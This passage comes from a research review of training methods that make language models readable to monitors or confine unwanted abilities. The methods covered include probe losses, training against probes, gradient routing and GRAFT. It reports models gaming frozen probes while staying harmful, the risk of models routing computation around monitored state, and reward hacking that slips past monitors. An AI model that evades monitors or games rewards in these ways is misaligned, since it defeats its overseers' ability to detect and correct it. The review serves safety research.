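Most of the 512 words are rare, so a head can get a low loss without reading the state. If a word occurs in 1 percent of passages, a head that always gives it a probability of 1 percent has an average loss of only 0.056 nats. Reading the state can reduce the loss by at most that much, so there is little gradient to make layer 6 store the word.

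Dingeto removed this shortcut by multiplying the loss on each occurrence by the inverse of the word's frequency, capped at 100. In the example, the passages that contain the word now count as much as all the others combined. The best constant answer is then a probability of about 50 percent, with a loss of about 1.38. The head can greatly lower its loss by telling the passages apart, which it can do only if the state contains the word in a readable form.

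With 64 words, the unbalanced loss was also sensitive to its weight. It worked at a weight of 1.0, but at 0.3 the AUC was 0.79–0.81, the same as the control. The head for the word eight positions back worked even at a weight of 0.03, where a fresh probe identified the word correctly 95 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent in the control. This head has to choose among 64 words, so giving the same answer every time can't do well.

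This supports the view that the target and the readout determine what an inner loss does. Changing only the scoring, with the same layer and chosen words, moved the result from no effect to nearly perfect readability. It also shows why the rule about fresh probes matters, since a developer who watched only the heads' training loss would have reported success.

### What a monitor gains, and for how long

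A monitor can use readable content to check what a verbalizer claims. On Pythia-160M, Dingeto's fresh probes ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965 on the RECAP model and 0.823 on the control. When an adversary edited the descriptions, choosing whichever false word lowered the reconstruction score least, the AUC was still 0.952 on the RECAP model but fell to 0.508 on the control, no better than chance. However, the adversary could change only the text, not the model's inner states.

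The verbalizer improved less. Trained on the RECAP model's states, it named words that were in the passage 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the control. A probe reading the same states was far more precise, so most of the remaining errors came from turning the states into text.

The benefit was limited to the chosen words. When Dingeto tested the monitor on the next 64 words in the ranking, which had no heads, its AUC was 0.66 on the RECAP model and 0.70 on the control. This limit is serious for safety work because the developer has to know in advance what an auditor will want to read.

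The readability also faded quickly once the heads were removed. Dingeto kept training the 64-word model on the next-token loss alone and fitted new probes as training continued.

| Steps without the heads | AUC, RECAP model | AUC, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.77–0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.77–0.79 |

Almost three quarters of the gain disappeared in the first 250 steps. The decline was the same on new text from the original source, so a change of training text doesn't explain it. Applying the heads' loss at every tenth step preserved much of the gain, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 after 2,000 steps. Developers usually fine-tune a language model several times after pretraining, so they would need to keep the heads, and labels for them, through every stage.

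### Stored content and used content

Even if a probe can read a fact perfectly from a model's state, the model may never use that fact. Dingeto tested for use by patching, which means overwriting a state during a run and measuring the change in the model's behaviour. Patching the state that the heads had trained changed behaviour by only about 0.003.

The RECAP objective gives no reason to expect more, because the heads' loss trains the lower layers to encode information but doesn't train the upper layers to use it. For example, a model's state could have two parts, u and v, with the upper layers computing the next token from u alone. If the heads train v to record whether the word "poison" has occurred, a fresh probe on v will be perfect. But the derivative of the next-token loss with respect to v is zero, and altering or erasing v doesn't change the prediction. The model may still react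 to the word "poison" through a second copy of the information, stored in u.

This would also explain the erosion. If the upper layers needed the chosen words in that form, the next-token loss would have preserved it after the heads were removed.

The patch may also have had little effect because later attention heads can look up the words again. It overwrites the state at one layer and one position, but the words are still available at earlier positions in the text. Ouro's later loops similarly rebuilt an intermediate concept from the prompt after Wang and Reid replaced it. A small effect therefore means that the model doesn't depend on this copy of the content, though it may well depend on the content itself.

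Even if the model never uses a copy of some information, a monitor can still read that copy to check a fact about the text, such as whether a passage mentions a certain chemical. Whether the model uses the copy matters more when the monitor is meant to predict the model's behaviour, or when someone hopes to change that behaviour by editing what a probe has found. Dingeto warns that a model could route its computation around the monitored part of the state. Nothing in RECAP prevents this, whereas gradient routing is meant to control where in a network a computation develops.

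### Harmfulness that a model detects and disregards

Chat models trained without an inner loss can also store content that they don't use. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a known hazard in which a safe chat model refuses fewer harmful requests after a company fine-tunes it on its own harmless data. The model may have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart and comply anyway.

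Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes for harmfulness to eight chat models and applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests in every version, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. One of these versions complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests, and an auditor relying on the probe alone would not have detected this.

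The difference appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins. In the versions that had become clearly more compliant, the distance between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size, compared with 87 percent in the others. The distance tended to be smaller in versions whose compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87).

This doesn't establish that the smaller distance causes the compliance. The model is computing the first word of its answer at that position, so the state may only reflect that it is about to comply. The finding is still useful for placing probes, since it suggests that a probe where the answer begins predicts the model's behaviour better than one on the request.

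Harmfulness also proved much more durable than RECAP's chosen words, which faded within 250 steps of ordinary training. The comparison is loose, because most of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning runs lasted only 200 steps and changed few parameters. One plausible reason is that chat models already rely on distinguishing harmful requests, while Pythia had no need for a list of recent words. If so, training would most easily keep content readable when the model already relies on it.

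### Reading a direction and pushing along it

A probe's direction can be partly relevant to behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model instructed to answer deceptively and examined a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's state into thousands of features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each.

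The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13 percent of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1 percent. Part of this difference is expected, because the shared features were chosen for their influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller (12 percent against 8.5 percent) when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The probe's top features therefore had some effect on the answer, but the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which ones mattered.

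A related test is to push the state along the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, did this with six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could read the answer to simple tasks almost perfectly from every model. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing in a random direction. Of the other five, it made the answers worse in four, all early in training, and improved them in one.

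These pushes are weak and applied at a single layer, and the upper layers may read the same information along a different direction from the one the probe found. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also points to differences between models. Hierarchical relations, which link a concept to a broader one, were linearly decodable in all four models it covers, but in Qwen3 14B the directions found this way often had only weak control over the model's output. Making content readable with an inner loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the same direction can be used to steer the model.

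### Using probes as the training signal

In RECAP, the heads' loss and the model's loss both fall when the content is easier to read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* instead trains the model against its probes, so the two have opposing objectives.

In this 2026 study, the researchers trained probes to detect an unwanted property and trained the model not to trigger them. The probes provided the only signal about harmfulness or honesty, and the researchers gave the model no example refusals to imitate.

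They trained two models to be less harmful. One was a Llama 3 8B from which they had first removed the tendency to refuse, and the other was Mistral 7B, whose developers never trained it to refuse. They also trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, to be more honest. At each step, the model answers a batch of prompts, and a probe gives every token of the answer a score z, which is positive if the token's state looks harmful or dishonest. Training minimizes

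average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL.

A token with a score of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the average, and one with a score of −0.4 contributes 0.6. A token at −1 or below contributes nothing, so the loss pushes states past the probe's boundary by a margin of 1 and no further. The KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have drifted from the original model's on ordinary instructions, and β sets the weight of this term.

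The harmfulness probe reads only layer 19, while the honesty losses come from probes at layers 20 to 35. The researchers compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any one of them fires. They also compared probes frozen at the start with probes updated after every training step. Each update runs the same labelled answers, 750 harmful and 750 harmless, through the current model.

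The table shows harmfulness scores, from 0 (harmless) to 1, for answers to 40 requests not used in training. In the prefilled test, the researchers wrote the first words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The last three columns show the share of correct answers on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Model and probe | Direct request | Prefilled answer | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
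|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before training | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Mistral, frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Mistral, updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama without refusals, before training | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama, frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
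| Llama, updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Llama, 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Original Llama with refusals | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Models trained against frozen probes learned to satisfy the probes while keeping much of the harmful behaviour. Training against probes that were updated during training reduced that behaviour sharply, and a set of 16 probes worked best. On prefilled answers, the retrained Llama was also far safer than the original model, whose refusals were intact.

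The model stayed useful, partly because the researchers picked the safest checkpoint among those that kept at least 95 percent of the original model's average score. They measured that score on fewer than 500 questions, so small losses would be hard to detect.

Qwen3-14B became more honest. The researchers asked it plain questions to establish what it believed, then pressed it to say otherwise. The share of answers consistent with its beliefs rose from 47 percent to 63 percent with linear probes, 70 percent with the non-linear sets, and 75 percent with sets of linear probes. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts they used to report results. For harmfulness, they chose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and tested it on another.

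### Harmless answers that are not refusals

A model can get a low harm score without refusing the request. At the selected checkpoints, explicit refusals made up at most 1 percent of the answers to harmful prompts. The models tended to reinterpret the request instead. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. Mistral's score of 0.01 therefore overstates how well it handles these requests.

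This happens because the loss penalizes only states that look harmful, so a polite refusal, a recipe and a string of repeated words can all satisfy it. With the honesty training, by contrast, answers stayed coherent and on topic. A developer could probably combine the probe loss with examples of good refusals, but the researchers did not test this.

The new behaviour survived the removal of the directions associated with refusal, but not further fine-tuning. Removing those directions raised the original Llama's harm score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the models with updated probes by no more than 0.07. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the score of the Llama trained against 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama's stayed at about 0.12. As with RECAP, the effect of the inner loss did not survive ordinary training without it. The researchers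 suggest that further fine-tuning may override the small update that made the model safe, though they have not tested this.

### What new probes could still read

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes. For harmfulness, the AUROC was 0.88 in the original Mistral and 0.85 to 0.87 in the retrained versions. In Llama it was 0.89 before retraining and 0.87 to 0.90 after. For dishonesty in Qwen it was 0.99 before and 0.98 to 0.99 after. Training had changed the models' behaviour, but linear probes could still detect these properties about as well as before.

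This is less surprising given the set-up. The probe loss applies to answers the model writes, whereas the new probes are tested mainly on existing answers that the model only reads. A model can stop writing harmful answers and still recognize them, and the loss does not directly reward it for making labelled harmful and harmless texts look alike. In the recipe for the "bomb" dish, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", although the answer was harmless.

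For the same reason, the test doesn't show whether a probe would catch the harmful answers that the retrained model still gives, which is the case an auditor would care about most. It shows only that the model still represents harmfulness. The honesty result is also limited because the probes were unreliable even before retraining. On the prompts where the researchers measured honesty, new probes had an AUROC of only 0.73 in the original Qwen, and retraining lowered this slightly, to between 0.69 and 0.72.

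### The objection to training on interpretability signals

Many safety researchers think developers should never train a model on the output of an interpretability tool. Developers need these tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. If they train on a tool's output, the model can improve its score by behaving better or by becoming harder to read, and they can no longer use the tool to find out which has happened. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two well-known versions of this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025.

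This question now matters in practice because Goodfire, an interpretability company, is developing methods that use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data.

Byrnes agrees with the objection for language models, unless interpretability tools one day become good enough to detect any problematic thought. He makes an exception for a design modelled on the brain, in which beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways. Training could then use an interpretability tool's reading of the beliefs to adjust only the desires, without directly altering what the tool reads. The probe-guided training has no such separation. Its gradient passes through the probe into the layers that the probe reads, so it is a fair test of the case that worries the critics.

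The results count against the claim that this training always destroys readability. The models improved on both harmfulness and honesty, and new probes worked about as well as those from before the training. But the results don't show that the method is safe to use on a frontier model. The training lasted 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and it adjusted only a small set of added weights in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers leave open what would happen under stronger optimization.

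Updating the probes could also make the problem worse in a longer training run. A model can escape a frozen probe by changing how it represents a property along one direction. If the probe keeps adapting, the model can escape it for good only by behaving better or by representing the property in a way that no probe of that kind can find. The study contains one small sign of this. When the researchers fitted a new probe after every step, harmfulness became harder to read in some of the later layers, though the best layers remained about as readable as before.

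The success of the new probes also depends on labels. The researchers knew which texts were harmful or dishonest, so they could fit a new probe whenever they needed one. An auditor looking for a kind of deception that nobody has recognized yet has no labeled examples to fit a probe to.

The objection applies less to RECAP, because RECAP rewards the model for being readable and takes its targets from facts the model cannot influence. But this means it can only be used for content whose true value someone can compute or label. A program can check whether a word occurred in the last 64 tokens but not whether a model intends to deceive its user, so RECAP has no obvious target for the content safety researchers would most like to read.

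One possible compromise is to train with one kind of tool and reserve another for audits. For example, training might use linear probes, while auditors use a verbalizer or ablations. The probe-guided study doesn't settle whether this would work, because it checked readability only with linear probes. A model that had learned to evade the reserved tool would have passed the same checks.

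## Whether a behaviour can be confined to parameters that can be removed

A computation is localized only if people can read it at a known place, the model depends on the weights there, and no other weights can do the same work. A developer who wants to delete a dangerous ability has to know that all three conditions hold. A probe that detects harmfulness at one layer establishes only the first, which is enough for a monitor.

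| Condition | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Fit a fresh probe at that place | The model may never use the information |
| Needed | Ablate the place and measure the behaviour | Ablation may have damaged the model in general, or left a dormant copy |
| Absent elsewhere | Ablate the place, then fine-tune the rest on a little relevant data | More or better fine-tuning might recover the ability |

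The fine-tuning test needs a comparison, because any network can learn a behaviour from enough examples. The fairest comparison is with a similar model that never saw the relevant data. If the ablated model learns the behaviour much faster than that model, some of the ability probably survived the ablation.

Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the others. The words Dingeto chose were readable at a layer whose state the model hardly needed, and Kerce's head ablations tested whether the model needed the heads but didn't check for copies elsewhere. An ability can also be removable without being readable, if it is stored in a known set of weights in a form that no probe can decode.

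### Blocking updates by the kind of data

Local learning puts a stop-gradient at fixed positions in the network, and it applies to every example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, made the stop-gradient depend on the data. If a is the output of some part of the network and sg is a stop-gradient, the next part receives

m·a + (1 − m)·sg[a],

where the developer sets m separately for each kind of example. The value is a whatever m is, so the prediction doesn't change. With m = 1 the gradient passes through normally, and with m = 0 it stops. A developer can therefore let the whole network predict a virology text while only a reserved region learns from it. After training, deleting the region should delete what it learned. Unlike local learning, routing needs no extra losses, because every weight still learns from the output loss.

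Routing may cope better with missing labels than filtering the virology texts out of the training data, though filtering might seem simpler. A filter misses any text that nobody has labelled. Suppose the model's prediction on dangerous text is u + v, where u is a reserved weight and v an ordinary one. Both start at 0, the right answer is 1, and half of the dangerous examples have labels. Labelled examples update only u, while unlabelled ones update both equally, so u grows twice as fast as v and learning stops at u = 2/3 and v = 1/3. Deleting u then leaves a third of the ability. A filter would have discarded the labelled half, but the unlabelled half would still have trained v to 1, leaving the full ability in place.

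Part of this advantage comes from splitting the task between two weights, since u and v would each reach 1/2 with no labels at all. Cloud and colleagues propose a stronger effect, which they call absorption. Once the region has learned useful features from labelled examples, it also helps predict related unlabelled examples. This leaves less error, so training pushes other weights less strongly to learn the same features.

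One of their experiments suggests that absorption can reach beyond the labelled data. They trained a 303-million-parameter language model and, whenever the word to be predicted was "California", let gradients pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in the middle layers. The output tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the gradients for those words had not been restricted.

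Cloud and colleagues tested for absence most directly in a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. During training, images of 0 to 4 could update only one half of this code, and images of 5 to 9 only the other. A penalty on the size of the code pushed each half towards zero on the other's digits. They then trained new decoders on one half at a time, without letting this training affect the code. From the half reserved for 5 to 9, the new decoder reproduced those digits but gave nearly the same output for every image of 0 to 4. This is hard to achieve, because codes learned from only one group of digits normally reconstruct the other group well too. However, the decoder, like a probe, can miss information that a stronger one would find.

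Their largest test gave a less clear result. In a language model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazard-related biology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion at first damaged performance on both. The damage became selective only after they briefly retrained the model on general text to repair it and then tried to retrain it on two biology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on general text. The removal was still far from complete, since a rise of 0.18 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by only about 17 percent. The rise was 0.17 when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the effect was not limited to those tokens.

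### Reserving a small part of a model for biology

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, a subject that made up 3.7 percent of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 perceptron neurons for biology. How the model trains on a piece of text then depends on that text's label.

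| Text | Part of the network that predicts | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All of it | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved weights | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled | All of it | All weights |

During training, the developer runs some texts with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

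Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the outputs of chosen parts of the network, which also changed the gradients of the weights underneath. On labelled biology text, SGTM runs backpropagation normally and then discards the updates to ordinary weights, so the reserved weights receive their true gradients.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters, a weak one that removed only articles classified as biology and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, where biology often appears. A score of 38 in their results means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38 percent less computation.

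| Test text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (higher is better) | 99 | about 95 | about 95 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment (lower is better) | 38 | 7 | 67 |
| General knowledge (lower is better) | 5 | −10 | −15 |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It reduced general knowledge by as much as training with 5 or 6 percent less computation would. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because the same amount of computation went into training them on a larger amount of general text.

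SGTM moved less knowledge into the reserved weights than these scores suggest. Before the deletion, the model's biology score was already 85, meaning it had learned only as much as an ordinary model learns with 15 percent of the computation. Most of its ignorance came from never learning the subject well, perhaps because the reserved part was so small. This matters only if a developer wants a knowledgeable version for trusted users as well as a safe one. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser variant with 256 reserved neurons, in which biology text could also update the embeddings and the perceptrons' output weights. Its biology score was 30 before deletion and 88 after, which is better evidence that the deleted weights held the knowledge.

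### Missing labels and relearning

To control the labelling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, left a random share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, and tried to remove the Spanish. With 20 percent unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After they deleted the removable parameters, it performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two token counts leakage, which here was 0.7 percent. Filtering out only the labelled Spanish stories would give a leakage of 100 percent by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

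They also found some direct evidence of absorption. When they ran Spanish text through the trained model with no masking, the gradients were relatively much larger in the reserved weights than in the ordinary ones. But Spanish is an easy case, because its vocabulary identifies it immediately. Real classifiers also make errors that are far from random, and the dangerous texts they miss may be the ones least like those they catch.

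To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on data that was half biology and counted the steps until the models' biology loss matched that of an ordinary model.

| Method of removal | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

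RMU corrupts a finished model's internal states on the unwanted subject. The model's quick recovery suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge. Restoring the SGTM model's biology knowledge took about two-thirds as much biology text as the whole training set contained, so little usable knowledge can have survived. But SGTM may have removed some of the knowledge only shallowly. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, although both models took about the same time to recover fully.

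In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this work to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Deleting a subject's modules had nearly the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data, at every model size they tried. In the 800-million-parameter model, the removal also withstood fine-tuning on about half a million tokens roughly as well as filtering did. They consider this fine-tuning a test against a limited adversary.

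However, a simpler method did about as well when all the labels were present. It trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small adapter for each subject. The ordinary weights are never trained on the restricted text, so routing isn't needed to keep knowledge out of them. When half the labels were missing, GRAM did clearly better, but it still left much of the restricted knowledge in place. After removal, it did as well on the restricted subjects as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for both filtering and the adapters.

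### Confining reward hacking to an adapter

A model usually learns about a subject from texts that someone can label in advance. But a behaviour such as reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in ways its developers didn't intend, appears only as the model trains. Developers can penalize the hacks that a monitor detects, but the model may then learn the ones that the monitor misses. Cloud and colleagues had seen this in a simple grid world, where an agent learned to avoid a forbidden square only when its supervisor could see which square it reached.

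*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the monitor to choose which parameters each answer updates, without changing the reward. The method, GRAFT, freezes a trained language model and adds two adapters of equal size, called retain and forget, to every layer. The model answers problems with both adapters on. Unflagged answers update both adapters, while answers the monitor flags update only the forget adapter. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

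Flagged answers also update the forget adapter twice as strongly. Otherwise, blocking one of two equal adapters would roughly halve the total update towards the flagged behaviour. The model would then learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, making the monitor a hidden penalty. In separate updates, the model trains with only the retain adapter on related problems where hacking is impossible, so that it keeps working in the form that developers will deploy.

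Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, using arithmetic puzzles that allowed several kinds of hack, only one of which the monitor could detect. Before this training, the model hacked in 4.7 percent of its answers. Penalizing flagged answers eliminated the detectable hacks, but the model switched to another kind in about 26 percent of answers. With GRAFT, the hack rate was as high as 38 percent during training and fell to 1.6 percent after they deleted the forget adapter.

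A model trained with the same adapters but no routing had a hack rate of about 22 percent after one adapter was deleted, so deletion alone doesn't explain the result. The GRAFT model also got better at the puzzles. On a version that ruled out hacking, Ward and colleagues report a gain of roughly 16 percentage points over the starting model, although the figures they list, 60.2 and 79.2 percent, differ by 19 points.

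The experiment is weaker evidence that routing can confine hacks the monitor never sees, because such hacks did not spread during GRAFT training. A model that already earns full reward from detectable hacks gains little by finding others. Ward and colleagues also trained a 135-million-parameter model in six simpler environments. Undetectable hacks appeared throughout training in some of these, and deleting the forget adapter still greatly reduced them. The forget adapter may have absorbed the undetected hacks, or it may already have made them so likely that they produced only small updates to the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, because the gradients in their exploratory runs did not separate between adapters as clearly as in SGTM.

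Removing the forget adapter also reduced hacking on tasks outside its training. On a set of programming problems, the model hacked in 39.6 percent of answers with both adapters and 9.9 percent without the forget adapter, close to the original model's 11.5 percent. So the extra hacking depended on the forget adapter, which had learned something broader than one trick.

In a larger test, they trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, but only a random fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt explicitly asked for hacks, the finished model produced none on 99 new tasks. Qwen3-32B before this training hacked on about 30 percent, as did a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings, and GRAFT without routing hacked on about 80 percent. With only 99 tasks and a single training run, the finished model's true rate could still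 be as high as about 3 percent. Without that prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than 5 percent of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks correctly.

The zero hack rate doesn't show that the model lost the ability to hack. GRAFT freezes the original weights, and without the adapters they produced hacks on about 30 percent of tasks when the model was told to hack. Deleting the forget adapter leaves those weights unchanged, so the retain adapter must be suppressing the behaviour, and further training might undo that. Ward and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in the model's tendency to hack, and note that ignoring an explicit instruction may itself be undesirable.

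GRAFT can also fail if the model comes to hack on every problem, because it then never produces an honest solution to reinforce. And because honest answers update both adapters, some useful skill may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. When Ward and colleagues left out the updates on the retain adapter alone, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six simpler environments, though it barely changed for Qwen3-8B.

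### What routing and per-layer losses each need to know

A per-layer loss needs a correct answer for the inner state to predict, whereas routing needs labels for some examples of the unwanted behaviour and a choice of where to put it. Nobody has to know how the model computes the behaviour, so routing is easier to apply to something like deception, where a monitor might catch some cases. However, Cloud and colleagues found their results sensitive to the choice of region and masks.

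A per-layer loss can make its target readable, while a strict routing mask ensures that labelled examples never directly update the protected weights. Those weights may still learn the same ability from unlabelled examples, or from harmless data that teaches overlapping skills, such as general biology, which covers much of what someone would need to misuse it. Routing doesn't make the reserved region readable, although Cloud and colleagues suggest that strong activity there could serve as an alarm.

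*Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) reduces what developers need to know in advance. It groups training texts by meaning without using labels, then uses gradient routing to train these groups into separate blocks of parameters. A developer could decide later which block to remove, but only if the unwanted material falls into a few groups.

No published experiment appears to have combined per-layer losses with gradient routing. The closest work uses losses to control which modules run, rather than which ones learn. *Self-Routed Tensor Adapters for Parameter-Efficient Universal Visual Adaptation* (2026) adds a loss at each adapter layer that trains it to recognize which domain an image comes from, with more weight on deeper layers. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) works without domain labels, using a loss at each routed layer that encourages clear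 assignment of each input to one module while keeping all the modules in use across the data. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes either gradient routing or a penalty on modules that perform well outside their assigned subject, but reports no experiments.

Combining the methods would take care, because a next-token loss at an inner layer would train the ordinary weights below it on any virology text unless the mask blocked those gradients too. A head that takes input only from the reserved neurons would be safer, and could make their contents readable while routing kept the same material out of other weights.

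### Whether a location stays put

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining, so a location that holds at one stage may not hold at the next. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked this in Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B as they fine-tuned them on tasks such as arithmetic and choosing pronouns. At each of many checkpoints, they searched for the task's circuit, a small set of components and connections that nearly reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. They measured how far the circuit had changed by adding up

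|effect of a connection before − its effect now|

over all connections. Circuits changed substantially during training, even for tasks that the model had already mastered, and attention modules changed much more than perceptrons did. This measure overstates migration somewhat, because a connection that simply grows stronger in place also adds to the total.

A second experiment tested whether the original location was still useful. Chen and colleagues found the 800 components most important to a task and fine-tuned only those, freezing everything else. This did better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 components chosen at random in the same proportions. The results improved when they chose the components from a model that had already been fine-tuned. This method is impractical because it requires doing the training first, but the improvement suggests that the important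 components had moved.

Location mattered slightly more for removing biological knowledge, which relies more on perceptrons. Forgetting reached 73.6 percent with the located components and 71.6 percent with random ones. For continuing a repeated sequence, which relies on attention heads, the figures were 95.5 and 95.2 percent. Locations can also shift during pretraining. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows the attention head most responsible for carrying information about grammatical agreement. In three training runs this role moved from a later layer towards the middle, and in two it moved to a later layer.

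In these studies, researchers found the locations after ordinary training, whereas routing assigns them. The perceptron modules in GRAM may also be more stable than attention heads would be. But Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and they list instruction tuning as an open problem in their summary. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

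The risk depends on when the developer deletes the module. If the developer deletes it before the later training, the ability can return only if the model relearns it from the new data. A developer who wants to offer the ability to trusted users has to keep the module. If later training runs with the module on and without routing, the shared weights can learn part of the ability. Dingeto's chosen words faded within a few hundred steps once the loss that maintained them was gone, and a separation created by routing could fade in the same way. Maintaining the separation would probably require labelling and routing the data at every later stage as well.
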